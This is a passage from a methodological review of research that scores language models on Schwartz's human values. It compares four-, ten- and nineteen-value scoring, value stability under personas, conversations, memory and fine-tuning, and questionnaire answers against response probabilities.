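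Centring explains some of this negative correlation, and a few highly variable scores can strengthen its effect for some pairs. But −0.46 is much more negative than −0.11, the average correlation that centring alone produces among ten equally variable scores.

Pooling is a bigger problem, because the 40 sets of answers used for the August correlations come from only four models, and the runs of one model resemble each other. The correlations therefore mostly reflect the differences between four average profiles. With four independent data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, and none in the table is close to that. One unusual model, as GPT-3.5 was in November, could produce a strong correlation by itself.

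Evidence from another set of models conflicts with this. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five value factors for language models and correlates them with the models' scores on Schwartz's values. The risk-taking factor correlates positively with self-direction (0.60), stimulation (0.58) and hedonism (0.49), and negatively with security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57). Schwartz's theory predicts this opposition between openness to change and conservation.

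These figures also limit how security and conformity can relate to each other. If two scores correlate at *a* and *b* with a third, the correlation between the two has to be at least

*ab* − √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

For security and conformity, this minimum is 0.557 − 0.438, or about 0.12. The two values must therefore be at least slightly positively correlated among these models, so the −0.46 and −0.44 in the table probably reflect four chatbots from 2023 more than language models in general. For self-direction and stimulation, the minimum is −0.30, so the formula doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

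The factors give less support to grouping achievement and power as self-enhancement. Achievement correlates at 0.66 with a factor for self-competence, but power correlates with it at only 0.10. Power is negatively related to social responsibility (−0.35), while achievement is unrelated to it (0.01). A model that endorses ambition may not endorse controlling others, and this difference is lost when both are combined into a single self-enhancement score.

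### Rescoring nineteen values as ten and four

Rozen and colleagues published average scores for all nineteen values, so anyone can rescore their profiles. The two tables below use the scores of six models answering as named people at temperature 0. The human figures are averages of the medians for the 49 groups, which only approximate the medians the same people would have on ten or four values. Both tables omit face and humility and include hedonism in openness to change.

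| Value | Models above people on its refined parts | Models above people on the basic value | Models above people on the higher-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Concern 6, nature 6, tolerance 6 | 6 | 6 (self-transcendence) |
| Benevolence | Caring 4, dependability 3 | 4 | 6 (self-transcendence) |
| Self-direction | Thought 6, action 6 | 6 | 5 (openness to change) |
| Achievement | Not divided | 1 | 0 (self-enhancement) |
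| Power | Dominance 0, resources 0 | 0 | 0 (self-enhancement) |
| Security | Personal 3, societal 4 | 3 | 3 (conservation) |
| Conformity | Rules 4, interpersonal 1 | 3 | 3 (conservation) |
| Tradition | Not divided | 1 | 3 (conservation) |

Two conclusions hold at every level. All six models score above people on universalism, each of its three parts and self-transcendence, and below people on power, both of its parts and self-enhancement. The August findings about Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 include both results.

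The result for self-direction is weaker when the values are grouped into four. All six models score higher than people on both kinds of self-direction, usually by a wide margin, but most score lower on stimulation and hedonism. Openness to change averages these values together, so the differences partly cancel. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.01 on self-direction, compared with 0.59 for people, but its score of −1.38 on hedonism puts it below people on openness. Gemma 2 27B is 0.76 above people on self-direction but only 0.03 above them on openness.

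Reporting only four values can also make the models look more alike than they are. All six score higher than people on self-transcendence, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B score slightly lower than people on benevolence, which concerns care for those close to oneself. Their higher self-transcendence scores come entirely from universalism. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B scores below people on self-enhancement but above them on achievement (0.23 against 0.08).

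Ten values are enough to show all of this, and using nineteen adds detail mainly on conformity and security. Four of the six models score higher than people on following rules, but only one scores higher on not upsetting others. On security, Gemini Pro scores higher than people on the societal part (0.60 against 0.32) and about a point lower on the personal part (−0.75 against 0.28). Gemma 2 9B shows a smaller split in the same direction, and Llama 3.1 70B shows the reverse. With ten values, Gemini Pro's security score is −0.08, which looks like mild indifference to safety of any kind.

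Changing the temperature can matter more than changing the level. With the same name prompts at temperature 0.7, Gemini Pro's benevolence score falls from 1.52 to −0.04. Its self-transcendence score drops to 0.26, below the human 0.46, although it remains above people on all three parts of universalism. Its power result now depends on the level:

| | Gemini Pro at 0.7 | People | Gemini Pro compared with people |
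|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −1.64 | −1.40 | Lower |
| Resources | −0.83 | −1.33 | Higher |
| Power | −1.24 | −1.37 | Higher |
| Self-enhancement | −1.00 | −0.88 | Lower |

Gemini Pro scores slightly higher than people on power when its answers are grouped into ten values. When the same answers are grouped into four values, it scores lower than people on self-enhancement. With nineteen values, it scores lower than people on controlling others but higher on wealth. In all three versions, power or self-enhancement is still the model's lowest score.

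### High among a model's values or higher than in people

Published summaries of this research contradict each other. Ye, Jin and colleagues write in their review *Large language model psychometrics* (2025) that language models tend to prioritize self-transcendence and conservation, with stronger inclinations toward universalism, benevolence, conformity and security. But three of the four models in the August study, one of the three studies they cite, scored below people on security. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues summarize their own August results in the introduction to the November article as a preference for universalism and self-direction and a rejection of power and tradition.

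Much of the conflict over security comes from comparing it either with a model's other values or with its importance to people. Security is fairly important to most people, with medians of 0.32 for societal security and 0.28 for personal security, so a model can rate it above its own average and still rate it lower than people do. The rescored profiles include two such cases.

| | Security | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
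|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.11 | −0.88 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.05 | −1.79 | 0.64 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.08 | 0.51 | −0.62 | −2.14 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.18 | −1.64 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.33 | −1.21 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.45 | 0.61 | −0.04 | −1.87 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.21 | −1.68 | 1.08 |

Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B both have positive security scores that are lower than the human score of 0.30, so it is accurate to say both that they favour security and that they give it less weight than people do. Among the ten basic values, security ranks third for people and between third and fifth for all six models.

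The claim about conservation remains unsupported even with the same distinction. Conservation ranks third of the four broad values in five of the six models, behind openness to change, as it does in people. It ranks second only in Llama 3.1 8B. Security is relatively high in most of these profiles, but tradition is low in all of them, and interpersonal conformity is low in five. A reviewer who reports a preference for conservation because security, one of the ten values, scores high has overlooked tradition and conformity, which are also part of conservation.

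The different prompts probably add to the conflict. In August, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the personality its creators wanted, and the model scored below people on security. Rozen and colleagues asked it to answer as a named person, and it scored above people on both kinds of security. A model could reasonably answer the two prompts differently, because a person has a body and a home to keep safe and a chatbot does not. Ye and colleagues cite both studies for the same general statement, although their results for GPT-4 conflict.

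### Profiles of newer models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the PVQ-40 to ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese companies. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used five versions of the prompt, ran each version ten times with the items in random order, and centred the scores.

With ten values, the models consistently gave priority to self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and little importance to power, achievement and tradition. Most models did not strongly favour conformity, security, hedonism or stimulation. These results agree with the older profiles on universalism and power, and do not support the idea that models favour conservation. The profiles hardly depended on the language of the questionnaire, since every model's English and Chinese scores correlated at 0.95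 or more.

Huang and colleagues also gave the PVQ-40 to 47 Americans, whose average profile correlated at 0.91 with the average profile of the models. This result and the "substantial divergence" from people that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reported for the 2023 chatbots can both be true, because a correlation compares the shapes of two profiles, while the *t* tests compared the score for each value separately. For example, GPT-4's rescored ten-value profile from the study by Rozen and colleagues has nearly the same order of values as the human profile and correlates with it at 0.94, but its power score is much lower, at −2.71 compared with −1.37.

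Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, also used the PVQ-40, but grouped the answers of Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1 into four values. The study used ordinal regression to estimate how the odds of a higher rating depend on the value an item measures and on the model, with openness to change and Gemini as the reference categories.

| Effect on the log odds of a higher rating | Estimate | 95% interval |
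|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence items | 1.27 | 0.67 to 1.90 |
| Self-enhancement items | −0.49 | −1.13 to 0.12 |
| Conservation items | 0.00 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| Further effect of self-enhancement items for DeepSeek | −2.08 | −5.28 to −0.10 |

The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for self-transcendence items as for openness items. Conservation and openness items were rated about equally. Gemini and ChatGPT rated self-enhancement lower than openness, but the difference was not clear. DeepSeek rated it much lower, though the interval is very wide and its upper end is close to zero.

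Segerer's near-zero estimate for conservation may conceal a difference between the models. The regression allows DeepSeek to differ from the others on self-transcendence and self-enhancement, but uses a single estimate for all three models on conservation. In the average ratings, DeepSeek was well below the other two on openness and much closer to them on conservation, so its conservation score relative to openness must have been higher than theirs.

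Segerer considers DeepSeek's low self-enhancement consistent with a collectivist culture, but leaves open whether the cause is the training data or a different idea of a chatbot's personality and role. The study includes only one Chinese model, so it can't separate the effect of culture from DeepSeek's other peculiarities. Huang and colleagues tested five Chinese models and found no divide between Chinese and other models. The only outlier was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, whose correlation with the other models averaged 0.70. All pairs among the other models correlated above 0.85.

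DeepSeek's comments, which Segerer quotes, suggest that its idea of a chatbot's role affects its answers. It wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions and no desire to impress others. Gemini also denied any personal wish to impress, but answered "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers and users judge its performance. The two models may differ less in their values than in whether they treat a portrait of an ambitious person as something that can apply to software.

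The comment is about success and recognition, which belong to achievement, so the choice of level matters here. DeepSeek might have rated the power items just as low, or much as the other models did. The self-enhancement score combines achievement and power, so it can't distinguish these possibilities, but Segerer has published the original answers, which could be scored as ten values to find out.

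## Whether a model's values stay the same across contexts and over time

A value profile tells us little if it holds only in the conversation that produced it. Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how stable models' values are. Kovač and colleagues found that models playing characters have less stable values than people do, while Lee and colleagues found that models' values are so stable that they resist change. Both studies scored ten values, so the number of values scored can't explain the disagreement.

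### The same questionnaire after different conversations

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, all since replaced by newer models. A second copy of each model played a human user and opened with a fixed message on one of five topics: a joke, a grammar check, a shared poem, the Battle of Hastings or a chess move. After three more messages, the researchers asked one item from the PVQ-40 and recorded the most probable answer. They repeated this for all 40 items, each time after the same conversation, so that no answer could influence another. The topics have little to do with values, so changing the topic should not change a model's value profile.

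The researchers measured ipsative stability by having each model answer as itself, and rank-order stability by having it play 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's books and 50 famous people. The table compares the two strongest models with human figures from two long-term studies.

| Respondent | Ipsative stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (famous people) |
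| Qwen 72B | 0.73 | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (famous people) |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Most models did much worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, had an ipsative stability of 0.17, and its chat version had 0.47. Every model trained to chat or follow instructions had higher ipsative stability than its counterpart without that training, but the training did not consistently raise rank-order stability. The researchers suspect that this training also makes a model worse at playing villains.

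The comparison with people favours the models, since two years of growing up is a bigger disruption than a chat about chess. Kovač and colleagues therefore conclude only that a model scoring below people is less stable than they are. Mixtral's 0.84 doesn't show that it is as stable as a person.

The 0.84 correlation also doesn't show that Mixtral has a distinctive profile, since most pairs of the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested correlated above 0.85 with each other. Huang and colleagues averaged many runs, which raises correlations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

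The way the researchers shuffled the answer options may also have raised ipsative stability. They used 50 shuffled orders and calculated stability within each one. If an item kept the same order in all five conversations, a model that tends to pick the second option would give that item the same rating every time, and its profile would look stable for a reason unrelated to values.

The test of rank-order stability lacks a noise baseline. The researchers compared conversations on different topics, but not two conversations on the same topic, so some of the changes in the characters' order may come from the randomness of any conversation. They also recorded the order with no conversation. The order after a conversation was closer to this starting order than to the order after a conversation on a different topic, so conversations seem to change the order in different ways.

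In longer conversations, the characters Mixtral played drifted towards its own value profile. Limited resources meant the researchers could test this only with Tolkien's characters, whose rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.17 after 35 and then levelled off.

Using fourteen topics instead of five gave a similar result (0.33 for Mixtral, 0.22 for the smaller Mistral 7B), and stability was lower for topics with longer opening messages. Choices were often less stable than questionnaire scores. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 when characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and 0.16 when they decided what to do with a lost bag of gold. Famous people's decisions about how much time to give to religion were more stable, reaching 0.68. Characters with higher benevolence scores gave more coins, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral.

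### One model as hundreds of people

Lee and colleagues had seven models fill in the PVQ-RR and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing three sets of 200 random personas. On average, a model chose the same option for an item in about 60% of its answers, even though the personas changed. They call this tendency to return to a default "inertia".

Part of their evidence is that the three persona sets gave nearly identical average profiles, with correlations of 0.994 to 0.997 on the PVQ-RR. This shows that 200 personas are enough for a precise average, but it is almost no evidence about whether personas change the answers. Two opinion polls of random citizens also give similar overall results, even though the citizens disagree with one another.

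The published scores show how weak this test is. Llama 3 70B's ten average scores have a variance of about 0.63. Even if its score on each value varied widely across personas, with a standard deviation of a full point, an average over 200 personas would have an error variance of only 1/200, or 0.005. The averages from two such sets would then correlate at about 0.63/0.635, or 0.99. The reported correlation for this model is 0.994.

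A better test compares a model's value profile with and without personas. Lee and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between the two, including 0.975 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.900 for Llama 3 70B and 0.949 for Llama 3 8B. But they don't say which questionnaire these figures come from. Rankings of ten values without ties can't produce any of them, because the nearest possible correlations are 0.976, 0.903 and 0.952. Rankings of five items can produce all three, since swapping two neighbours gives 0.900, one tied pair gives 0.975, and two tied pairs in one ranking give 0.949. The figures therefore probably describe the five moral foundations, so the evidence that Schwartz profiles stay stable under personas is weaker than it looks.

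Their own results also include a large exception, the effect of religion on tradition. The effect size was *d* = 1.42, meaning that the averages of two religious groups differed by 1.42 standard deviations. Personas without a religion averaged 2.48 on tradition, and Orthodox Christian personas averaged 4.32. Religion's effect on universalism was only 0.32. The analysis covers three models, including one (Command R+) that isn't among the original seven, and scores humility separately from tradition.

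The figures for tradition and power are each the largest difference among 28 pairs of religious groups, so they would be above zero even if religion had no effect. With about 170 answers per group for a three-item value, chance alone would produce a largest difference of about 0.2. The difference for tradition is far larger than that, but the difference for power is 0.19 on six items, so religion may have no effect on power scores. Comparing religion with sex is unfair for the same reason, since sex has only one pair of groups and a largest effect of 0.17.

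The effect on tradition also means that a model's average depends on how its personas are chosen. Seven of the eight religious categories are religions, and the researchers drew from all eight equally. Based on the group averages they report, this mix gives a tradition score of 3.85, but the score would be 3.26 if half the personas had no religion. The three persona sets agree on tradition because the researchers chose the personas in the same way for each set.

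### Why the verdicts differ

Kovač and colleagues test whether a character still differs from the others in the same way when the conversation changes, while Lee and colleagues change the character and test whether the average stays the same.

In the earlier example, two of the three characters exchange all their scores in a new conversation, and rank-order stability is −1. But the average score on every value stays the same, so a researcher who looks only at averages would find no change.

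The findings are compatible and may have the same cause. If a model keeps drifting back to a default profile, its averages will be steady and its characters will be hard to tell apart after a long conversation. Mixtral's characters behaved this way. Lee and colleagues cite the earlier study both for the claim that models' answers are unreliable and for the claim that their values are stable.

Whether stability is good depends on how the model is used. It helps a company that wants its assistant to hold the same values with every customer, but it is a problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate 200 different citizens.

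### What four or nineteen values could have shown

Scoring four values instead of ten would probably have raised the rank-order correlations that Kovač and colleagues reported, without any change in the models. Noise lowers the correlation between two occasions, and if the scores are equally reliable both times, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the reliability. If the true correlation were 0.67, ten-value scores with a reliability of 0.64, the human average for the PVQ-40, would give an observed correlation of 0.43, the same as Mixtral's for Tolkien's characters. Four-value scores with a reliability of 0.80 would give 0.54. A reader who compared that with a human figure for ten values would think that most of the gap between models and humans had closed.

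The PVQ-40 lacks the items to score all nineteen values, but some of its ten values could be split. Characters might keep their rank order on following rules but not on avoiding upsetting people, and the combined conformity score would show only an intermediate level of stability. The researchers' code is on a project website, so anyone can rerun the open models and keep the item ratings needed for either rescoring.

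Lee and colleagues publish ten value scores for each model in each persona set, and the four higher-order values can be calculated from these. If each basic value is weighted by its number of items, and face and humility are again left out, the order of the four values is the same in all three persona sets for five of the seven models.

| Model and higher-order value | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
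| Claude 3 Opus, conservation | 0.434 | 0.510 | 0.438 |
| Claude 3 Opus, self-transcendence | 0.401 | 0.471 | 0.445 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, openness to change | 0.096 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, conservation | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.073 |

In the third set, self-transcendence replaces conservation as Claude 3 Opus's highest value, and openness now ranks above conservation in Claude 3 Sonnet. Across the four values, the rank correlation with the first set is 0.80 for both models. Across ten values, it is 0.99 for Opus and 0.96 for Sonnet. A researcher who scored only four values might report that Opus had changed its top priority, when in fact two scores were nearly tied and a new draw of random personas reversed their order.

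Scoring only four values would also have made the effect of religion harder to see. Orthodox and non-religious personas differ by 1.84 points in tradition, but this gap would add only 0.37 or 0.61 points to the difference in conservation, depending on which of the two averages the researcher uses.

Scoring nineteen values instead of ten would leave tradition as it is, but could change the result for universalism. The small overall effect of 0.32 might mean that religion hardly matters for any part of universalism. Or religious personas might score higher on concern for all people and lower on tolerance, much as the parts of universalism had opposite correlations with age in the Italian sample. The ten published scores don't show which explanation is right, but the models answered all 57 items, so the researchers could calculate nineteen scores from the original ratings.

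### Agents that talk and remember

In both studies, nothing a model said in one conversation carried over to the next. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave models a memory. They simulated a society of 1,238 agents, each based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, that debated subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B each played all the agents. Agents had about six conversations on average, and after each one the model summarized the debate and its likely effect on the agent's values. Later prompts included that summary.

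The study uses two scales from the World Values Survey instead of Schwartz's values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each agent's position on each scale from the conversations, using five possible labels. The results can't be compared with the figures above, but they show how a coarser criterion changes the amount of drift found in the same data.

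Under the strict criterion, an agent assigned to one end of a scale matches only if it leans clearly towards that end. Under the lenient criterion, a "balanced" label also counts as a match. An agent is counted as having drifted if the verdict on all its conversations differs from the verdict on its first two.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values at first (strict) | Same (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
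|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Merging the labels "leaning traditional" and "balanced" cuts measured drift by more than half for every model, because a move between them no longer counts. Scoring fewer values similarly hides changes by treating different answers as the same.

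More than half of the agents never clearly expressed the values of the people they represented, so low drift here doesn't mean that they kept those values. The share of agents who were both traditional and survival-oriented was 10.3% as assigned, but by the end it was 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Most of that shift must have happened before the first measurement, so the drift rates don't include it. A study that starts measuring after the first conversation can find stable values even when the model has already stopped following its instructions.

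The drift rates have other weaknesses. The final verdict covers the whole history, including the two baseline conversations, which makes drift harder to detect. But a judge that gave a different label on a second reading would create drift where there was none, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate for this reason. They also ran a version without demographic details, in which strict drift rose to between 3.7% and 8.5%, but these rates correspond to only three and seven of 82 agents.

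Memory can also let an agent rewrite its own values. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a world short of water and let them revise a written statement of their values and moral limits once they had stored enough important memories. Within 40 steps, five agents revised their statements when this threshold was low, two when it was medium and one when it was high. The amount of change therefore depended partly on how often the agents could revise their statements. The experiment ran once per threshold and produced no Schwartz scores.

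### Updates, fine-tuning and the missing study

No published study appears to have followed a language model's answers through repeated use, added memory, fine-tuning or an update and scored those answers with four, ten and nineteen values. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues came closest by testing four chatbots in August and November, but they didn't publish a comparison of the two rounds for each set of values, and their prompt may have changed between rounds.

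Several other studies have some of the data needed for such a comparison. *Value Portrait* found minimal differences between three versions of GPT-4o but a large shift between two versions of Mistral Small, where universalism rose from 0.08 to 0.40 and benevolence from −0.22 to 0.92. Averaging the two gives a rise in self-transcendence from −0.07 to 0.66, so a four-value profile would have detected the shift, but not that benevolence rose more than three times as much as universalism. The study has no separate scores for caring and dependability, the two parts of benevolence, so it is unclear whether both rose.

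Zhang and colleagues compared successive generations of models on ten values and concluded that a model's scores cluster more tightly with each generation, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But in their table, the spread of scores grows across recent GPT models, from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. They also found that asking a model to reason step by step changes its scores, raising hedonism and achievement the most. If a company turns on reasoning by default, a researcher could mistake the effect of the new setting for a change in the model's values.

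Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can be used to change a specific value. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes models trained to give lower ratings to one of the ten values at a time. Ratings of new descriptions of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings of the other nine values moved by an average of 0.18 to 0.56. That average can't show whether the values opposite the target rose, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Ten scores also can't show whether training a model to value conformity less affects both kinds of conformity equally.

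Other work tracks changes within a conversation or a task. In *Model vs. User* (2026), a Qwen model began conversations strongly favoring one side of the trade-off between self-direction and security. This preference weakened over later turns as the user pushed the other way, although the researchers had not instructed the model to change. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), by contrast, models facing a series of worsening dilemmas ranked ten values in the same order throughout, from universalism first to hedonism last, but the strength of each preference changed. Claude's score for universalism rose from 0.268 to 0.339, which a rank correlation would not show because the order stayed the same.

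*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tested models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The values that all the models shared were present in both the first and last versions, and no model came to favour deception or power-seeking. But a value counted as shared if it appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, whatever its priority, so it could fall from first place to last and still count as stable.

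The most detailed scores come from *ValueFlow* (2026), which measures how a change in one agent's values spreads to others. It scores 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. Researchers already group that survey's items into ten and four broader values, so they could use these data to test whether an influence that is obvious in a few narrow values disappears in the broad ones.

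### A before-and-after design

An experiment on people is a good template for the missing study. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's values. They asked 200 Americans to write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

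Every participant answered a values questionnaire after each piece of advice. To avoid repeating questions, the researchers split the PVQ-RR into three forms of 19 items, with one item for each refined value. The forms gave similar results for the four higher-order values in a test on 100 other people. Average scores on some values still differed by up to 0.37 points between forms, so the researchers varied the order of the forms between participants. Otherwise, switching forms could have produced an apparent shift in values as large as the one they were looking for.

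Their main score combined the four values into a single contrast:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence)/10

The numbers are the items for each value on one form. The effect of the conversation is then the change in the chatbot group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (chatbot after − chatbot before) − (control after − control before)

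Personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the chatbot groups than in the control group (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

In the narrower scores, the rise came mainly from self-enhancement, which went up by 0.54 to 0.59. The centred score for self-transcendence fell because people had started to rate everything a little higher, though its raw ratings hardly fell. Rahman and colleagues noticed this side effect of centring because they also reported raw scores.

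The researchers did not analyse the nineteen values, so we don't know whether participants came to care more about achievement (success), resources (wealth) or dominance (control over others). One item per value is too little to judge a single person. But different people received different forms at each stage, so the group's answers cover all three items for every value, and the researchers could calculate at least rough group averages for these three values.

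Applying this design to a language model would be easier in some ways. A model that starts each session with an empty context can't remember its earlier answers, so a researcher can repeat all 57 items. Separate forms are necessary when memory carries over, as it did for the debating agents, or when the questionnaire might be in the fine-tuning data. The control would be a copy of the same model that has an equally long conversation about something neutral, or, in a study of fine-tuning, a copy trained for just as long on unrelated text. Testing many copies at each stage gives the noise estimate that Kovač and colleagues lacked and makes even the nineteen narrow scores precise.

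## Value scores taken from generated text and from choices

A questionnaire records how a model describes itself or the person it is playing. Researchers can also score the text the model writes and the choices it makes. They can calculate how likely it is to write a response that expresses a certain value, have a classifier label the values in its text, or make it choose between two actions. The medical dilemmas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues wrote were a small example of forced choice. For all of these methods, someone first has to decide which value a text or action expresses, and that decision limits how detailed the scores can be.

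### Tagging responses with values

*Value Portrait* tagged GPT-4o's responses with values based on which people identified with them. It collected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and GPT-4o wrote five responses to each. About 46 people per response rated how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in the PVQ-21. For example, if people with higher benevolence scores identified more with a response (a correlation of at least 0.3), it was tagged with benevolence.

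This differs from asking annotators which value they see in a text. The team tested samples from two older datasets that annotators or models had labelled that way. Only 5% of the items in one sample and 10% in the other had labels that matched the values of the people who identified with them. When the team asked GPT-4o to write responses expressing a particular value, only 11.25% of the responses correlated with that value.

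Many of the tags may still be accidental. The team calculated 5,200 correlations, one for each pairing of 520 responses with ten values, and found 549 that were significant and at least 0.3 in absolute value. With 46 people, chance produces a correlation that large about 4% of the time, so about 220 would be expected even if no response were related to any value.

The tags also depend on the PVQ-21, so nobody can use them to score nineteen values. Scoring nineteen would require a new survey in which the raters fill in the PVQ-RR. The number of correlations would then rise to 9,880, which would produce more accidental tags unless the survey had more raters.

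### Questionnaires compared with response probabilities

The *Value Portrait* team asked models to rate the responses, which is still a form of self-report. Song and colleagues instead calculated how probable each response was as the model's own reply to the question. They used the 286 positive tags and scored value *c* as

score(*c*) = average over questions *q* of [ average over responses *r* tagged with *c* of log *P*(*r* | *q*) ]

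where *P*(*r* | *q*) is the probability that the model would write response *r* to question *q*. They compared the resulting order of the ten values with the orders from the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21.

| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
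| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Scores from the two questionnaires agreed with each other much more closely than either set agreed with the probabilities (agreement between the PVQ-21 and the probabilities averaged 0.28). In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the probabilities than in the PVQ-40. Most other values moved up in some models and down in others, so a researcher can't apply the same correction to every model's questionnaire scores.

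Song and colleagues used the human data to check one possible explanation, that the tagged responses don't measure values. They estimated the tags from four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. These remaining participants identified more with responses whose tags matched their questionnaire profiles, so the tags carry some information about people's values, even if many individual tags are accidental.

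The scoring formula is a bigger concern. Every additional word lowers a response's probability, so a long response is less probable than a short one whatever it expresses. When the researchers divided by length, the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. But some questions have more predictable answers than others, and each value is scored on a different set of questions. Subtracting the average for all five responses to a question would remove this difference in predictability. Without that step, the figure of 0.31 may understate how well the questionnaires match what models write.

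### Hiding the value that an item tests

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognize what each item is about. They asked seven of the models whether an item measured a given value and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for perfect recognition and is lowered by both missed values and false identifications. The average F1 was 0.69 for PVQ-40 items and 0.09 for the tagged responses.

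They then reworded the items of the PVQ-40 and a personality questionnaire to make their subject less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. If models relied on recognizing the value, their ratings of different items for the same value should agree less after the rewording.

For the personality questionnaire, this happened in all eight models. The PVQ-40 result was weaker. The share of variation in ratings that depended on which value an item measured fell from 53% to 43% (chance would give 23%), with a drop in only five of the eight models (*p* = 0.078). However, the rewording did not hide the values very well, since the models' recognition score dropped only from 0.70 to 0.63. Agreement between the questionnaire and the probabilities also rose after the rewording, as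 one would expect if obvious items distort the questionnaire profile.

Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models, the version with this training showed a clearer difference between values than the version without it (61% against 42%). With the reworded items, the two versions were almost the same, at about 45%. Kovač and colleagues found that models with this training have more stable value profiles, and some of that stability may come from recognizing the same obvious items every time.

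When the researchers gave models personas, such as a young or a right-wing person, the changes in PVQ-40 scores resembled real differences between groups of Europeans, but the changes in the probabilities did not. The average similarity was 0.60 for the scores and −0.03 for the probabilities, where 1 means changes in exactly the same proportions and 0 means no relation. The questionnaire changes were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of each profile. A profile averaged over hundreds of personas may therefore describe how a model fills in questionnaires for those characters rather than how it would write as them.

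### A yardstick for differences between levels

The correlation of 0.74 between the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 gives a sense of how much the order of ten values changes when only the questionnaire changes. For ten values without ties, the formula for Spearman's correlation implies

average squared change in rank = 16.5 × (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.74, the average squared difference in rank is 4.3, so a value typically moves about two places. With ρ = 0.31, it typically moves between three and four places. If the two orders were unrelated, it would move about four.

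Suppose security ranks third in a PVQ-21 study and fifth in a study that groups PVQ-RR answers into ten values. Any change of questionnaire would produce a difference of about two places, so this one may not be due to the PVQ-RR's greater detail. Scoring the same answers at several levels of detail avoids this problem.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model shows the same values in different tasks. They used 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, and 5,144 situations from four datasets. Twenty of the configurations used models trained to chat or follow instructions. Each model did four tasks: it rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, wrote its own answer, and chose between that answer and the prepared ones. The models filled in the PVQ-40 separately.

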